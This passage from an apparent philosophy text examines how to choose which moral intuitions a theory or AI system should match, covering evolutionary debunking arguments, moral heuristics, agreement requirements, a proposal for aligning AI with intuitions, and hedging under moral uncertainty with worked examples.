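Freiman points out that a driver who cares equally about everyone faces the same problem. She could do more good by working the two hours and donating the money, but if every driver reasons this way, cheating spreads. A driver who thinks the rule exists only for its benefits will break it whenever reporting seems pointless. Freiman therefore argues that utilitarians should want people to regard some intuitions about personal conduct as correct, not merely useful, while using calculation to settle public policy.

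Advice to individuals can amount to a public rule. If every driver in the city uses the same app, and it tells each of them to let the passenger go, its advice is in effect a rule that costs them $100,000 a month.

When the aim is prediction, that purpose determines which intuitions a theory should match, but purpose determines less in the other two rows. If we advise the driver to do what she would endorse when calm, we assume that her calm choice has more authority than her angry one. If we compare $4,000 with $100,000, we assume that total losses are what matter, whereas a retributivist would report the passenger because he deserves it.

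### Where an intuition comes from

Another approach is to discard intuitions whose origin gives no reason to trust them. Peter Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene apply this approach to the judgement that nobody should push the large man off the footbridge.

Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains as those people judged moral cases. According to Freiman, cases of direct harm, such as pushing someone, produced more activity in areas associated with emotion than cases such as pulling a lever. People who approved of direct harm to save more lives also took longer to answer, which suggests they had to overcome a feeling. Singer and Greene think evolution explains the feeling. Our ancestors could kill one another by hand, so an aversion to doing this helped them live together, but they had no way to kill by pulling a lever.

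Singer argues in *Ethics and intuitions* (2005) that if moral intuitions are left over from our evolutionary history, it is unclear why they should have any authority. His argument about the footbridge has three steps:

1. People object more to pushing than to pulling a lever because evolution gave them an aversion to harming others by hand.
2. It makes no moral difference whether someone kills by hand or from a distance.
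3. The extra objection to pushing is therefore no evidence that pushing is worse.

In *Should we trust our moral intuitions?*, Singer (2007) defends the second step by saying that bombing people is no better than clubbing them. *Fresh Air?* explains that he uses the argument against the common practice in ethics of rejecting a theory because it conflicts with most people's intuitions.

The brain scans and the evolutionary history support only the first step. The second is a moral judgement, and someone who thinks that harming a person through direct physical contact is especially wrong will reject it. The argument also has less force against the judgement about the transplant. Most people would presumably still object if the surgeon used a robot to cut up his visitor from another room. Researchers could test this, and if people did still object, an aversion to physical contact would not explain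 their objection.

Greene's second argument concerns unfamiliar problems. On the website Edge, he compares the brain to a camera with automatic settings that are quick and usually good enough, and a manual mode that is slower but can handle unusual shots. In *Beyond point-and-shoot morality* (Greene, 2014), he argues that moral psychology favours certain forms of consequentialism. Dale (2020) summarizes the reasoning in *Neurons and normativity*: people should trust conscious reasoning over automatic emotion when a problem is unfamiliar, and consequentialist judgements come from conscious reasoning.

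Dale criticizes the notion of unfamiliarity that this argument relies on. That notion is hard to apply to the surgeon case. Our ancestors never saw a transplant, but they must often have seen people who stood to gain by killing someone innocent.

### Moral heuristics

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has a broader explanation of mistaken intuitions. He thinks people answer many moral questions with *heuristics*, rules of thumb that work well in ordinary cases and fail in unusual ones. These rules still feel obviously right when they fail, so people who reject them can seem heartless.

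One such heuristic is to punish betrayal. In an experiment, people chose between two cars at the same price. In a serious accident, drivers of the first car had a 2 per cent chance of dying. Drivers of the second had a 1 per cent chance of dying from the crash and a 0.01 per cent chance of being killed by the airbag. More than two thirds chose the first car. When the choice was simply between a 2 per cent risk and a 1.01 per cent risk, people took the lower one.

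The dislike of betrayal that serves people well in the trust game seems to mislead them here, because an airbag cannot make promises. This is unusually good evidence of a mistake because it does not depend on a moral theory. The buyers presumably want to survive, yet they choose the car in which they are nearly twice as likely to die. But Sunstein admits that some of them may accept the extra risk because they hate the idea of being killed by a safety device.

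Most moral mistakes are harder to demonstrate. In another experiment, people set penalties for companies whose vaccines or birth control pills had harmed someone. Most chose the same penalty whether it would lead the company to make a safer product or to stop production, leaving only more dangerous products on sale. Sunstein thinks they were matching the penalty to their outrage. To show that this is an error, he relies on the principle that a law's consequences count for something, which he expects people with very different moral views to accept.

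But this principle is too weak to show that they were wrong. A retributivist can agree that consequences matter and still think that what the company deserves matters more. A stronger principle, that good consequences often outweigh desert, would imply that the identical penalties were a mistake, but retributivists don't accept it.

Sunstein thinks moral heuristics may still be worth keeping. A society may do better if its members treat "never kill an innocent person" as an absolute rule, because people who look for exceptions tend to find ones that suit them. He also has no objection to reflective equilibrium, provided people remember that even their firmest judgements may come from a heuristic. Singer (2005), in *Intuitions, heuristics, and utilitarianism*, goes further. He thinks heuristics undermine the objection that utilitarianism clashes with common intuitions, and show why reflective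 equilibrium is the wrong way to test a moral theory.

### Replies to the debunking arguments

Singer still has to trust some intuitions. In his 2007 article he says that one death is surely a lesser tragedy than five, however it comes about. Evolution might explain this judgement too. Singer thinks moral thinking evolved partly because it helped people cooperate in situations like the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a tendency to weigh everyone's interests equally could have helped in the same way. If an evolutionary explanation discredits the aversion to pushing, it may also discredit impartial concern.

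Singer also relies on judgements about cases. *Is it reasonable to rely on intuition in ethics?* (2015) notes that his argument for giving much more to famine relief uses the claim that a man walking past a drowning child should save her, even if he gets his suit muddy.

Singer could reply that we have an independent reason to think five deaths are worse than one, since each death is a loss to the person who dies. But his opponents can also give a reason not to push the man off the footbridge, since he has not agreed to die. Both sides would then be comparing reasons, as DiGiovanni recommends, and the evolutionary history of their feelings would no longer decide the matter.

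In *What Are Moral Intuitions and Why Should We Care About Them?*, Allman and Woodward (2008) reject the assumption that judgements are better without emotion. They accept that misinformation and bias shape some intuitions, but argue that emotional responses can carry information people have learned but cannot put into words.

One example is the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people draw cards from several decks to win or lose money. Some decks offer large prizes but lose money overall. Healthy participants start to avoid these decks before they can say why, and skin measurements show signs of aversion even earlier. People with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, an area involved in emotion, show no such signs. They keep drawing from the bad decks, sometimes even after realizing that these decks lose money.

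In another example, closer to morality, a woman with damage to the front of her brain watched a concentration camp survivor describe how he and two other boys had promised to stick together. When one began to limp, soldiers shot him, and his friends were too frightened to protest. When asked to name the survivor's three strongest emotions, she said pain, anger and sadness, while most people include guilt and shame. She rated what the boys did at 2 on a scale from −5 (most unacceptable) to 5 (most acceptable), reasoning that either three people would die or one would. She may have been right about the choice, but she seems to have missed that the promise mattered.

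Emotion may also help people foresee how others will respond. In Bernard Williams's story, Jim knows that if he kills one prisoner, the captain will spare the others. Someone really in Jim's position would have to wonder whether a man willing to murder all the prisoners would keep his word, and what he would demand next. Allman and Woodward suggest that intuitive revulsion at the offer could reflect a lifetime of learning about such people.

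Players in the card game soon see whether they are winning, but people rarely get such feedback on their moral judgements. Allman and Woodward partly address this difficulty by arguing that intuitions are more likely to track what matters when experience of similar real events has shaped them. On torture, they would therefore give more weight to the intuitions of someone who has suffered it than to those of an official who has not. By the same standard, intuitions about footbridge and trolley cases deserve little trust, so Allman and Woodward are close to Sunstein on such cases.

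### Requiring agreement

Debunking an intuition requires deciding what is morally relevant, which people dispute. A designer could avoid some of these disputes by requiring a theory to match only the intuitions that almost everyone who understands the question shares.

Supporters of this requirement compare intuitions to scientific observations. If some scientists carefully repeat an experiment and do not see the original result, a theory gains nothing by predicting that result unless it can also explain why they missed it. Similarly, a theory would gain nothing by forbidding the push from the footbridge, because roughly 40 per cent of people in some surveys would allow it.

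A bare majority is not enough reason to match an intuition, because majorities change. In the United States, for example, the majority view of same-sex marriage moved from disapproval to approval within about a decade. Some judgements had much wider support in online surveys of 77 to 196 people.

| Judgement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| It is sometimes wrong to kill others | 99% |
| We should sometimes keep our agreements | 99% |
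| We should sometimes help people | 97% |
| Keep a promise to give $1,000 to one charity rather than give $1,001 to an equally good one | 77% |
| Punish a fully reformed murderer when this would do no good | 39% |

However, the top three rows rule out very little. A theory that counts lives, one that subtracts 10 points per killing and one that bans all killing all imply that it is sometimes wrong to kill. These theories give different answers about the surgeon and the trolley driver, and the uncontroversial judgements are not enough to choose between them. A theorist can get further by combining shared judgements to reach a conclusion that few people accept at first, as Singer does with the drowning child.

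It is also unclear whether the judgement about the transplant counts as uncontroversial, since a minority of people would operate. On one definition, an intuition is uncontroversial if everyone shares it, or if a large majority does and there is good reason to think the others are mistaken. Whether the minority are mistaken here depends on whether their lower concern for others makes them miss something or frees them from a misleading emotion. Requiring agreement therefore raises the same questions about reliability that it seemed to avoid.

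A stricter requirement is that a theory should fit the uncontroversial intuitions and also explain why people disagree about the rest. A theory can do this by letting a number vary between people, such as how many extra deaths they would consider as bad as pushing the man. This describes their disagreement well, but it doesn't help a designer who has to choose one number for everyone.

### A limited set of reliable intuitions

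Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević (2024), in *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions*, combine agreement and reliability in a proposal for AI systems. They would use moral intuitions rather than personal preferences, and they define moral intuitions as automatic judgements that people hold with confidence. They expect people who take a moral point of view to look for cooperative solutions, because people in many cultures approve of helping their group, returning favours and sharing fairly.

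Researchers would first collect these intuitions in experiments designed to reduce bias. They might warn participants that the wording of a problem can sway them, ask them to consider the opposite answer, or show them images that counter racial stereotypes. They would then look for reasons that justify the intuitions and make them consistent. Cecchini and colleagues call any remaining disagreement a *reasonable intuition conflict* if both sides are provably free of bias and have compelling reasons, but favour different forms of cooperation. They would leave these conflicts to politics.

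Some people, for example, want driverless cars to be shared public vehicles, which would pollute less and serve those who cannot afford a car. Others want private ownership because it gives people more freedom to travel. Cecchini and colleagues think both views could survive the first two stages, and that Europe might then choose public vehicles and the United States private ones. The proposal thus starts with intuitions people may share across cultures, revises them by reflection, and lets each society decide any remaining disagreements.

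The stages may work less well than this suggests. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, encouraging people to consider other descriptions of a case did not reduce the effects of wording. The search for justifications can also produce false ones. Greene describes an experiment in which people chose among identical pairs of tights and mostly preferred those on the right, but explained their choices by the knit or the elasticity. It is also hard to see how anyone could prove that an intuition is free of bias, so many conflicts that reach the third stage may not meet the definition.

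People everywhere approve of helping their own group, yet the experiments are meant to remove prejudice against other groups. To separate loyalty from prejudice, researchers need a moral standard that does not come from the intuitions they collect.

### Hedging between targets

A designer who is still unsure which target is right can give each one a *credence*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures her confidence in it. To evaluate an action, she multiplies each target's score for it by her credence in that target and adds the results. She then chooses the action with the highest total, which philosophers call maximizing expected choiceworthiness. This method treats moral uncertainty the way expected utility theory treats uncertainty about facts, such as whether it will rain.

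Suppose a hospital has promised a kidney to an old man when a young mother arrives who would gain many more years from it. Keeping the promise scores 0 on every target. The scores for breaking it are:

| Target | Credence | Score | Credence × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intuitions | 0.4 | −10 | −4.0 |
| The local culture's intuitions | 0.3 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Choices people endorse after reflection | 0.3 | 8 | 2.4 |
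| **Total** | 1.0 | | **−0.1** |

Since −0.1 is less than 0, the hospital should keep its promise, even though breaking it scores above 0 on targets with 60 per cent of the credence. The universal target prevails because breaking the promise scores further below 0 on it than above 0 on the others. The margin is very small. If the designer lowers her credence in the universal target from 0.40 to 0.39 and splits the 0.01 equally between the others, breaking the promise scores about 0.07 and becomes the better choice.

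Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, compare this method with following whichever theory has the highest credence. Both methods recommend keeping the promise here, but they often disagree. In their example, a woman has 80 per cent credence in a theory that ignores animals and 20 per cent in one that counts their welfare equally. Eating meat gives her 10 units of welfare and takes 100 from an animal, so it scores 10 on the first theory and −90 on the second. The theory she finds most credible permits it, but its expected score is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−90) = −10, which is lower than the score of 0 for abstaining.

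Those two scores are easy to compare because both theories measure welfare in the same units. The hospital's three targets may have no common unit. If a target's scores only represent a ranking of actions and gambles, doubling them all leaves the target unchanged but can change the total.

| Change to the scores | Expected score of breaking the promise | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.1 | keep it |
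| Double the universal target's scores | −4.1 | keep it |
| Double the local culture's scores | 1.4 | break it |
| Make the gap between the two options 10 on every target | 2.0 | break it |

The bottom row is a simple case of a standard remedy, rescaling the theories so that their scores have the same variance. With only two options, this seemingly neutral step removes all information about how strongly each target favours one of them, so the result is the same as a vote weighted by credence.

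Hedging can also give an unlikely target too much influence. A target with a credence of 0.001 that scores breaking a promise at −1,000,000 contributes −1,000 to the total, which outweighs everything else. This is Pascal's mugging again, with an extreme moral view in place of the stranger.

Hänni and Popper adapt a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to show what form a rational compromise must take. Suppose that each theory and the person deciding all satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and that whenever every theory ranks one gamble at least as high as another, so does she. Her own scores must then be a weighted sum of the theories' scores:

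U = c₀ + c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₙuₙ

Here u₁ to uₙ are the theories' scores, c₀ is any constant, and the weights c₁ to cₙ are non-negative. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness fits this form, and so does following a favourite theory, which gets a weight of 1 while the others get 0. The theorem does not determine the weights, so it leaves the problem of units unsolved.

One form of bargaining between theories picks the option with the largest product of the theories' gains. Suppose two theories have equal credence. The first values outcome A at 1 and outcome B at 0, and the second values A at 0 and B at 1. Bargaining recommends tossing a coin between A and B, which maximizes the weighted sum of the theories' values only if the theories have equal weights. If the first theory instead values A at 2, bargaining still recommends a coin toss, but this maximizes the weighted sum only if the second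 theory has twice the weight of the first. No fixed weights explain both recommendations, so Hänni and Popper consider this procedure irrational over several decisions. Its supporters could answer that the recommendation stays the same because the procedure ignores the theories' units, which is an advantage if nobody knows how to compare those units.

The theorem also assumes Independence, which Allais rejected. If people still choose Gambles 1 and 4 after careful reflection, no utilities represent their choices, so there are no scores to put in the table for the reflective target.

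### Whether the choice is circular

All of these methods use some intuitions to judge others, but that alone does not make them circular. Dismissing the judgement about the footbridge on the grounds that only the number of deaths matters would be circular, since nobody who accepts the judgement could accept that premise. The argument about airbags avoids this because it relies on the buyers' wish to survive. Someone can have that wish, feel the aversion to betrayal and then conclude that the aversion has misled her.

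Defenders of the agreement requirement cannot support it with a controversial moral intuition, so they appeal instead to how philosophers already work. Philosophers usually claim that their starting points have wide support, and they seldom use views about abortion to argue for a general moral theory. But they have also relied for decades on the footbridge case, which the requirement would exclude. Existing practice therefore only partly supports the requirement.

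Cecchini and colleagues reply to the charge of circularity by arguing that some moral assumptions are unavoidable. Even deciding which facts to include in a description of a case requires a view about what is relevant. They would rather rely openly on the norms of liberal democracy and science than on arbitrary, unstated values. This is sensible where people already accept those norms, but it gives someone who thinks that loyalty to her own group should come before equal treatment no reason to accept the results.

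Hedging between the methods does not avoid the problem, because a designer would need credences in the methods, a way to compare their scores and a rule for combining them, and she could be uncertain about that rule too. At some point she has to use a rule without hedging it, but she can at least choose it before she sees its results. In the kidney case, keeping the promise scores higher before rescaling and breaking it scores higher afterwards, so a designer who had seen both results could choose whichever scores justified the answer she already preferred.
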